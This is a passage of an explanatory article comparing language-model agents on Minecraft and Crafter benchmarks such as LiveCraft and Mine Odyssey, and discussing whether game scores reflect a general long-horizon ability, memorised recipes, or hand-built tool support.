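| Basic tools, real time | 48.0 | 35.0 | 51.2 | 28.6 |
| Basic tools, paused | 70.5 | 45.2 | 81.0 | 75.7 |
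| Macro tools, real time | 95.5 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 80.6 |
| Macro tools, paused | 95.5 | 83.8 | 94.1 | 87.2 |

In real time, switching from the screen to macro tools raised every system's average by at least 67 points. No two systems using the same interface and clock differed by more than 36 points. GLM-5.3-Flash scored below Claude Opus 5.5 in all six settings, but with macro tools it scored three times as high as Opus did from the screen.

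The macro tools also determine which parts an item requires and include a method for fighting the dragon, so they do some of the planning, as Odyssey's library of hand-written skills did. The basic tools leave the choice of subgoals to the model, so Opus's rise from 30.3 to 51.2 with those tools better measures how much perception and movement alone had held it back.

The macro tools helped much less outside ordinary survival play. Routines for smelting iron and finding strongholds are little use in a maze or on a parkour course. On the 20 community maps in real time, Opus averaged 10.8 points playing from the screen, 28.4 with basic tools and 39.6 with macro tools. The other three systems gained less than four points from replacing basic tools with macro tools.

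In ten-hour runs played in real time, Opus scored 32.9 from the screen, 48.7 with basic tools and 89.5 with macro tools. With macro tools and a paused game, it passed 73 of the 76 checkpoints and defeated the Ender Dragon. This was the only one of the 24 long runs in which the dragon was defeated.

No system earned full marks on any of the 29 tasks when playing from the screen in real time, but Opus completed 3 of the 50 extra community maps in the full version of the benchmark. The next table shows the lowest and highest scores among the four systems on each survival stage.

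| Stage (screen, real time) | Checkpoints | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and shelter | 14 | 21.4 | 64.3 |
| Stone tools and food | 13 | 23.1 | 76.9 |
| Iron tools | 15 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Diamond mining | 10 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Nether resources | 11 | 0 | 18.2 |
| Stronghold search | 10 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| End-portal access | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Dragon fight | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Scores fell sharply once the player had to go underground. The stronghold search was an apparent exception because the systems earned their points there by making and throwing eyes of ender, which they could do where they stood. None of them reached the stronghold.

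Tools also failed to help where a task required fast reactions. Six of the 20 maps involve timed jumps, falls or combat, and in real time the average score on these was five points or less with every interface. On the 14 slower maps, basic tools raised the average from 9.6 to 28.0. The average on Apocalyptic fell from 15.0 to 6.3 with basic tools. In two of the screen runs on that map, the player died without fighting the waves, so those agents had probably not worked out what the map required.

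### Separating the clock, the picture and the controls

An agent that plays from the screen has to decide quickly, understand the picture and control the player precisely. *LiveCraft* tried to separate these difficulties on the survival stages by changing one at a time.

To test the effect of time pressure, the researchers slowed the game to half and a quarter of normal speed, and also tried pausing it. Across the four systems, pausing cut deaths from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time. Scores changed little, and no system completed a stage at any speed when playing from the screen.

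This comparison probably understates the value of time to think. The two-hour limit counted clock time, including time when the game was paused for the model to reason, so paused runs contained much less play. DeepSeek's runs averaged 81 minutes of play in real time but only 7 minutes with the game paused. It still scored 21.0 when paused, against 27.7 in real time.

The remaining tests used the paused game and changed what the agent received, how it acted, or both:

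| What the agent received | How it acted | DeepSeek | GLM | Opus | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | keyboard and mouse | 21.0 | 21.4 | 38.4 | 15.8 |
| Screenshots and a text readout | keyboard and mouse | 30.7 | 23.7 | 55.8 | 22.7 |
| Text only | keyboard and mouse | 42.2 | 45.1 | 38.6 | 27.7 |
| Screenshots only | basic tools | 29.8 | 24.4 | 32.6 | 16.0 |
| Text only | basic tools | 70.5 | 45.2 | 81.0 | 75.7 |

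The readout gave the player's position, direction, health, hunger and inventory, and the block the player was aiming at. It helped every system, which suggests that they had trouble getting these facts from the picture or keeping track of them. Replacing the pictures with text helped three systems further. Opus did best with both pictures and text, so it probably got something from the pictures that the text left out.

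Replacing screenshots with text alone made no difference to Opus's score, and adding basic tools alone lowered it by about six points, but making both changes more than doubled it. GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern, gaining 12 points from text, almost nothing from the tools and 60 from both. One reason is that a command such as "mine this block" is useful only if the agent can specify the block. With text, the agent could copy the block's coordinates, but with screenshots it had to point to the block's position in the picture, so misreading the picture still ruined the action.

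The interface's effect therefore doesn't divide neatly into a share for seeing and a share for acting, except for GLM-5.3-Flash, which gained about 24 points from text and nothing more from adding the tools.

These averages come from eight runs each, and one checkpoint is worth about one or two points. GLM's gain of 2.3 points from the readout is therefore only one or two checkpoints, while the gains of more than 40 points are much too large to come from so few. The version with screenshots and basic tools was also at a disadvantage because it showed the player's view through a separate program and the inventory as a separate image.

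### Why did progress stall?

When the systems played from the screen in real time, they averaged 20.6 points on the survival stages, earning 13.1 in the first quarter of a run and only 3.5 in the second half. In 13 of the 32 runs, they passed no checkpoints. In the second half of a run, they gained 12.6 points with basic tools and about 40 with macro tools.

*LiveCraft* attributes the stall partly to memory. The basic tools store a map and notes, while an agent using the screen has neither and must remember what it has seen. As in MineExplorer, players in the screen runs failed most often because they got lost. An agent that classified the records gave this as the reason in 65 of 224 runs.

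In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash died underground, lost its equipment and spent the rest of its time looking for the place where it died. Pausing the game while the model thought did not help.

Later checkpoints are also harder, so a stall alone does not prove that memory is the problem. Su and colleagues tested memory more directly by keeping the interface the same and changing only what the agent could store and look up. Their agents received screenshots and a text readout, and acted through low-level commands such as walking to a point. They had to defeat the Ender Dragon, with 24 milestones on the way and a limit of 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play.

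Their memory system saves every screenshot with the player's position, actions and results. Software builds an index that the agent can search by place, time or event, and the agent adds its own notes, plans and short programs. In one game, the agent had noted a pale animal on a hillside as possible food. It enlarged the stored picture, saw that the animal was a wolf, and left it alone.

Without lasting memory, GPT-6 Astra reached an average of 6.3 milestones over three worlds. It reached 12.7 with the best existing memory system and 16 with the new one. When Su and colleagues removed only the stored pictures, the average fell to 9.7, which suggests that remembering what the world looked like is a large part of the difficulty. But none of the 48 runs completed the dragon task. Sixteen milestones only go as far as picking up netherrack, the common rock of the Nether, so the agent still had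 to find blazes, endermen and the stronghold.

### GPT-6 Astra's early stops

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest overall score when playing from the screen in real time, 7.3 out of 100 across the 29 tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash was second lowest with 9.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 17.0. Astra also had the fewest deaths, largely because it often stopped playing.

It ended all 16 of its screen runs on the survival stages early, after 5 to 56 of the 120 available minutes. Across all six settings, it ended 108 of its 168 stage and map runs early, after a median of 15 minutes, and 63 of those runs scored zero. Its final messages generally acknowledged that it had not reached the goal. After two fatal falls on one map, it wrote, "I stopped rather than risk the remaining three lives."

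*LiveCraft* concludes that early stopping explains Astra's low scores, because it got as far as the others when it kept playing. The ten-hour runs support this only in part:

| Ten-hour run | Time Astra played | Astra's score | Scores of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, real time | 161 minutes | 1.3 | 15.8 to 32.9 |
| Screen, paused | 10 hours | 15.8 | 17.1 to 40.8 |
| Basic tools, real time | 31 minutes | 7.9 | 39.5 to 48.7 |
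| Basic tools, paused | 10 hours | 43.4 | 39.5 to 59.2 |

With basic tools, Astra's result depended heavily on whether it continued playing. When it played from the screen with the game paused, it used the full ten hours but still scored lowest, slightly below GLM and 25 points below Opus. Each score comes from a single run, so the small gaps mean little, but stopping early cannot explain the gap to Opus. Astra may be more likely to keep playing when a game is going well, so its longer runs may overstate how well its shorter runs would have scored if it had continued.

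The software around the model may contribute too, since Astra was the only one of the four that ran in Codex. In the tests by Su and colleagues, every run on the dragon task continued to the step limit. With every memory system, Astra passed more milestones on that task than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, although its lead was tiny without lasting memory. The tests did not include the newer Opus 5.5.

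### Why did the same model lead Mine Odyssey?

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mine Odyssey*, tested eight models on finding their way around Minecraft copies of real places, such as the White House, Ueno Park in Tokyo and the liner Queen Mary. Each of the 180 tasks names 2 to 12 places that the player must visit in order. A task counts as a success only if the agent reaches all of them and then declares that it has finished. Four of the models also took part in *LiveCraft*:

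| Model | LiveCraft survival stages, screen in real time (average score) | Mine Odyssey (tasks completed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 23.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.8 | 15.6% |

In both tests the agent sees screenshots and the game keeps running while the model thinks, but much else is different:

| | LiveCraft, screen in real time | Mine Odyssey |
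|---|---|---|
| Goal | gather, craft, explore and fight, or complete a community map | visit named places in order |
| Finding the way | the agent has to search | the game's map has markers for the places |
| Monsters | present in survival play | none |
| Changing the world | the player can dig and build in survival play | the player can open doors and climb ladders but cannot dig |
| Controls | holding keys, turning the camera or clicking, one call at a time | commands that the agent can combine in its own programs |
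| Ending a run | the agent can simply stop | the agent declares the task complete, up to three times |
| Limit | two hours per survival stage | six hours or 500 decisions |

The agent never learns the exact coordinates of a destination. Markers on the map show where to head, and a marker appears in the player's view within 32 blocks. The agent still has to find an entrance, choose a staircase and notice when it has reached the wrong floor. The player counts as having arrived when it is within 3.5 blocks of the destination and no more than 1.5 blocks above or below it.

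Astra used the controls efficiently, averaging 106 decisions per task compared with 251 for Opus 5.5. In a copy of New York's Plaza Hotel, it tried single movements on a staircase, then combined four turns and walks into one command that took it once around the stairwell. It then wrote a loop that repeated the pattern three times, climbing three more storeys with a single decision.

Astra was also better at giving up on a wrong route. In the White House, Astra and DeepSeek came through the same doorway and found the way ahead blocked. Astra turned back and reached the next room by another hallway in 2.4 minutes. DeepSeek searched the same few rooms for 143 minutes, until it ran out of decisions.

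Astra's tendency to stop early had less effect here, probably because an agent has to choose an action at every step and can end a run only by claiming success. There were also no monsters, so a player could stand still without being attacked while the model thought. Cao and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so how much each contributed is unclear. They also ran Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort and Astra at medium, while all four systems in LiveCraft used medium.

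Extra navigation aids made little difference to the weaker models. Cao and colleagues gave DeepSeek and GLM a readout of the player's position and direction, a small map always in view, and destination markers visible from any distance. These raised DeepSeek's success rate by 6.1 percentage points and GLM's by 4.0. In another test, the researchers drew the route on the ground with arrows. DeepSeek's success rate fell by 2.8 points, and GLM's did not change. That even a visible path did not help suggests that these models had trouble turning what they saw into movement.

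### Other attempts to finish Minecraft

No agent playing from screenshots defeated the dragon in LiveCraft or in the tests by Su and colleagues, but several language-model agents defeated it in 2026 with other interfaces.

The longest of these games comes from Google DeepMind. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu put four copies of the same agent into a new world and told them to defeat the dragon (*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026). Each agent controlled one player by writing short programs with Mineflayer, the library that Voyager also used, and read the text that came back. The agents shared notes and talked through the game's chat. Nobody gave them roles, a plan or functions for particular Minecraft tasks, though Mineflayer itself can find paths, dig blocks and craft items.

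They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes:

| Time since the start | What the team had done |
|---|---|
| 1 h 42 min | made iron tools, found diamonds and lit a portal to the Nether |
| 5 h 30 min | collected 15 ender pearls |
| 10 h 46 min | worked out roughly where the stronghold was |
| 13 h 17 min | opened the portal to the End |
| about 21 h | realized that crystals on top of the pillars kept healing the dragon |
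| 27 h 14 min | defeated the dragon |

An agent threw two eyes of ender from different places to find the stronghold. An eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, so the agent recorded both directions and calculated where the lines crossed. The crossing point was 43 metres from the portal room.

The dragon fight took nearly 14 hours, slightly longer than everything before it. The dragon killed players 69 times in the End, out of 605 deaths in the whole run. Minecraft guides explain that the crystals heal the dragon, and the model had learned a great deal about the game in training, but the agents didn't act on this fact until more than seven hours after opening the portal. They then climbed columns of dirt to reach the ten crystals and destroyed them by hand.

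Faldor and colleagues list the main kinds of help the agents had. Mineflayer gave them the exact position of blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock, and details of the dragon's internal state. In some ways this was more help than LiveCraft's basic tools give, since those report only what the player could see. The game was also on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill the player. The result comes from a single run.

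As it played, the team also extended its own interface by writing 42 helper functions, including one that kept a player afloat in water. Nineteen minutes into the game, one agent warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting, and a function that avoided the fault appeared in 655 of the 2,783 programs that the team wrote before winning. A fixed list of tools cannot improve in this way. The team's calls to the model up to the win cost about $520 at the introductory price.

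According to Faldor and colleagues, two community projects had already reported victories. In one, a Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty in September 2026 using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The same project supplied LiveCraft's macro tools. The other project combined a planner with a model that selected actions, and played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world known from speedruns.

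## Do good results in these games show a general ability?

Researchers who test agents in Crafter or Minecraft mostly want to know how those agents would handle long tasks elsewhere. They can infer this from the results only if the games require abilities that those tasks also require.

### The case for a general ability

*BALROG* argues that games test agents over the long interactions that many realistic tasks require. When it appeared in 2024, most tests of agents, such as browsing websites or fixing bugs, involved at most a few dozen exchanges between the model and its surroundings, while a game of Crafter takes around a thousand turns. Crafter also resembles real work because it has a new map each game, steps that depend on earlier ones, and competing needs. A builder, for example, has to schedule the trades on a site in the right order while keeping money coming in. An agent that handles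 these demands can presumably plan, keep track of a situation and recover from mistakes, and it would be odd if those abilities worked only in games.

According to BALROG, Crafter tests navigation, exploration, resource management and the ability to work out which earlier action led to a result. BALROG lists long-term planning only for Baba Is AI, MiniHack and NetHack. Park and colleagues, by contrast, see planning as the main thing Crafter shares with Minecraft.

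### Have the models simply read the guide?

Even on a new map, a model may be using Minecraft recipes it memorized in training. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) tested Codex, the code-writing model that DEPS used, on these recipes before any play. Codex gave the right ingredients for 81% of the 37 items in Minecraft's tool tech tree and for 66% of all items. When the quantities also had to be right, the figures were 69% and 55%. A model from the early 2020s could therefore write most of the route to a diamond from memory.

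Some researchers have tried to avoid testing recall by choosing material the model is unlikely to know. SPRING claims that Crafter was new to GPT-4, and MineExplorer removes tasks that depend on recipes a player could not guess. Changing the game's rules is a more direct test, because a model that relies on recall will then be wrong.

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) altered Minecraft's crafting recipes and compared Voyager with their agent, also called ADAM. Both agents used GPT-4-turbo, and each had three runs of up to 200 steps. The numbers in brackets are the average steps in successful runs.

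| Agent and recipes | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, original | 3 of 3 (8) | 3 of 3 (10) | 3 of 3 (27) | 2 of 3 (113) |
| Voyager, altered | 2 of 3 (95) | 2 of 3 (152) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| ADAM, original | 3 of 3 (23) | 3 of 3 (33) | 3 of 3 (53) | 3 of 3 (68) |
| ADAM, altered | 3 of 3 (28) | 3 of 3 (52) | 3 of 3 (94) | 2 of 3 (109) |

Voyager was faster than ADAM at making the early tools with the original recipes but far slower with the altered ones, so its speed came largely from what GPT-4-turbo already knew. However, the altered recipes put Voyager at an extra disadvantage, because its functions report what is missing when a recipe fails. Yu and Lu left those messages unchanged, so the messages could still describe the old recipes.

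ADAM learns recipes by experiment. It starts a game with every item it has found so far, tries an action several times, and asks the language model which items caused the result. It then removes the suspected causes one at a time. If the action still works without an item, that item was not a prerequisite. ADAM's success shows that a model can find new rules when it can restart the world with a chosen inventory, which an ordinary player cannot do.

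In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can correct its own mistaken beliefs. They used the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a text version of the game in which every valid action succeeds. They changed which items a recipe needs, which action produces an item (mining, crafting or smelting), or both. After 3,000 steps, they counted how many of 67 target items the agent had the right requirements for.

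When the model had to revise the requirements itself, it got 57% right under the original rules and 30% with altered requirements. When it had to revise its choice of actions, altered actions cut its accuracy from 93% to 12%. XENON, an agent that uses ordinary software to make these revisions, stayed at 97% throughout. The software counts failures, removes an action from the available actions after repeated failures, and treats the recipe as wrong once all three actions have failed. It then guesses new ingredients based on similar items the agent has already obtained.

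So a small model keeps relying on what it remembers, and a simple record of failures fixes much of the problem. But XENON still did better when Lee and colleagues supplied the true recipes. In ordinary Minecraft with a learned controller, it obtained 79% of its targets with those recipes and 54% when it had to learn them.

Stronger models also struggle when facts contradict what they know. *SciGame* (2026) tests whether models can discover the laws of a simulated world. On one set of tasks, nine models found the real law from four observations in 58.6% of episodes on average. When the laws were false versions of the real ones, none of the nine succeeded. On another set, GPT-6 Astra found 9.7% of the false laws from preset observations and 16.7% when it chose its own experiments. Four observations may be too few to identify an unfamiliar law, even without a misleading memory. In that case,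 the models must have found many of the real laws partly by recognizing them.

A different approach is to ask whether an agent can work out a game's rules by watching it. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, had an agent explore a rewritten version of Crafter for a single episode, with no goals or rewards. A language model then wrote many candidate laws as short programs. Each has a condition, such as a zombie being near the player, and an effect, which gives probabilities for what happens next. The system combines the laws that apply:

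p(v) ∝ φ₁(v)^θ₁ × φ₂(v)^θ₂ × …

Here φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to outcome v, and θᵢ is the weight of that law. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of moving left and 20% of moving right, while another gives 30% and 70%. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.24 for left and 0.14 for right, so the combined chance of moving left is 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. If the second law keeps predicting badly, its weight falls to zero and the chance returns to 80%.

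Khan and colleagues' method predicted the game better than a strong earlier method in 16 of 23 scenarios. This is only partial evidence that the method did not rely on recall, because they kept Crafter's rules, and the model that wrote the laws may have already known them. The system also received the complete state of the game, and the main test was prediction, which is easier than playing.

Recall explains why agents know what to do, but knowing the rules is not enough to play well. BALROG found that GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although when asked, it correctly said that this was very dangerous.

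### Who did the planning?

Hand-built help may supply some of the ability that a test is meant to measure, and LiveCraft's macro tools are the clearest case. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) measured the effect of such help in six other games, including Tetris, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the number puzzle 2048. The share of runs that beat random play rose from 60% without help to 87% with a text description of the game and a memory of earlier moves.

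In Sokoban, memory did not change the model o4-mini's average score of 1.3 boxes or levels, but the text description raised it to 5.3.

The description gave the positions of boxes and walls and left the choice of moves to the model, so this gain reveals planning that poor visual perception had hidden. The memory part is harder to interpret because it includes lessons that a stronger model, o3, wrote about earlier moves. In the game 2048, where a random player scored 100, GPT-4o scored 70 on its own and 107 with memory, and some of that gain is due to o3.

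A result obtained with this kind of help can still be meaningful, since people also work with maps and notes. But it describes the model together with its software, and a company that used only the model for office work would not have that software.

### How much can ten games show?

Gemini 3 Pro's progress of 57.3% in Crafter comes from ten games and has a standard error of 4.4 points. If a second model had the same standard error, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(4.4² + 4.4²), or about 6.2 points. A common rule is to trust only differences of at least two standard errors, because smaller ones could easily be luck. Here that is 12.4 points, or nearly three achievements per game. To detect a difference of one achievement by this rule, each model would have to play about 75 games.

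Averaging over several games helps distinguish some models. Across BALROG's six games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6 ± 1.9% progress, GPT-4o 32.3 ± 1.5% and Llama 3.1 70B 27.9 ± 1.4%. GPT-4o's lead over Llama is just over two standard errors of the difference, and Claude's lead over GPT-4o is about an eighth of a standard error.

Three runs per condition can show only very large effects. Voyager made iron tools in all three runs with the original recipes and in none of the three with the altered ones. If the recipes made no difference and three of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three successes would fall in the runs with the original recipes one time in 20. The evidence is stronger because Voyager also took about twelve times as many steps to make a wooden tool with the altered recipes.

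A standard error also measures only random variation within one setup. *lmgame-Bench* found that rewording a carefully prepared prompt could change results by more than a standard deviation.

### Can a model get better with practice?

A person who plays Crafter badly usually improves with a few days' practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether models also improve, using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI picked it because models are unlikely to have learned it in training and because it requires almost no spatial reasoning. Models had the rulebook, could take notes, and played the opening part 10 or 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of the games counted.

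The models' scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an expert player reached. The models explored little, although the choice of cards before a game can double the best possible score. They also managed fatigue badly. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each took 2.1, and a random player took 3.5. A detailed strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

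Newer models have overtaken this result. Epoch AI's regularly updated page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that average model scores passed the median human score with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a run of ten games with a run of two, scoring each run by the better of its last two games. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. Part of Astra's first jump came from a single card that lets a player avoid most fatigue. The best human player had also found the card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

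The benchmark is relevant to survival games partly because agents must manage fatigue, a maintenance goal like food in Crafter. The July models neglected fatigue to pursue objectives, much as SPRING neglected water. The game is also unfamiliar, so it shows how agents perform without the knowledge they bring to Minecraft. It does not test whether agents can find their way through a landscape, which is where Minecraft agents most often fail.

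Direct evidence from Crafter is more limited and comes from smaller models. One of these models got worse with practice when its prompt included full records of earlier games.

### Twenty-seven hours of software and twenty minutes of Minecraft

Language models can now finish very long software tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new tasks with checkable answers.

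A person takes about twenty minutes to get a first diamond in Minecraft. Yet in LiveCraft's diamond stage, no system playing from the screen in real time scored more than 20 out of 100 in two hours.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain, but not by enough to matter here. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves almost 12.

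The two lengths measure different things, though. METR's hours measure how hard a task is for people, who write code slowly but can easily see a tree and walk up to it. Models write code quickly but struggle to see and move around. Software also comes as text, stays where the agent left it, and usually lets the agent undo a mistake and run a test, while a Minecraft player loses sight of everything behind the nearest hill. When LiveCraft gave Opus 5.5 the world as text with basic tools and a paused game, its average on the survival stages rose to 81, so length alone does not explain its lower score before.

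Training probably matters as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Software can check Crafter achievements just as easily, so a likelier reason games have lagged is that companies have not made training on them a priority, as Epoch AI suggests for its card game.

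Even success on long software tasks does not predict success across research work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. So "long-horizon" describes a task better than it describes an ability. A long task needs some mix of planning, memory, perception, error correction and judgement, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another.

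### Do game scores predict other scores?

If one general ability explained all these results, models that did well in games would also do well on other tests. *lmgame-Bench* used rank correlation to compare how eight models ranked on its games and on 20 established tests. Rankings on Sokoban agreed strongly with rankings on mathematics and coding tests, and rankings on the courtroom game Ace Attorney agreed strongly with those on language tests.

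With eight models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing five games with 20 tests gives 100 correlations, so about five should reach that value by chance.

*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), by contrast, found that results in contests modelled on the television series *Squid Game* correlated only weakly with three common tests. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, was 0.37. Noisy scores also lower correlations, so these weak correlations do not prove that the abilities are separate.

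Neither study includes Crafter or Minecraft, and model rankings differ even between Minecraft tests. Across the four models that played both LiveCraft from the screen and Mine Odyssey, the rank correlation is −0.2, because GPT-6 Astra came last in one and first in the other. Four models are too few for a reliable figure, but this result would be hard to reconcile with a single ability to play Minecraft.

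Training experiments give better evidence than correlations because they change one thing and keep the rest fixed. *lmgame-Bench* trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on simplified versions of Sokoban or Tetris, then tested it on other tasks.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban on a larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris with one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
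| Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks), 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (buying items on a simulated website) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on a box-pushing game made the model better at stacking blocks and at shopping tasks, so something general carried over. It did not improve the model's mathematics, which was already close to the maximum score, and it made its database queries worse. The tasks that improved resemble box-pushing in that each move changes what is possible next. Survival games share this feature, but the experiment did not train a model on one.
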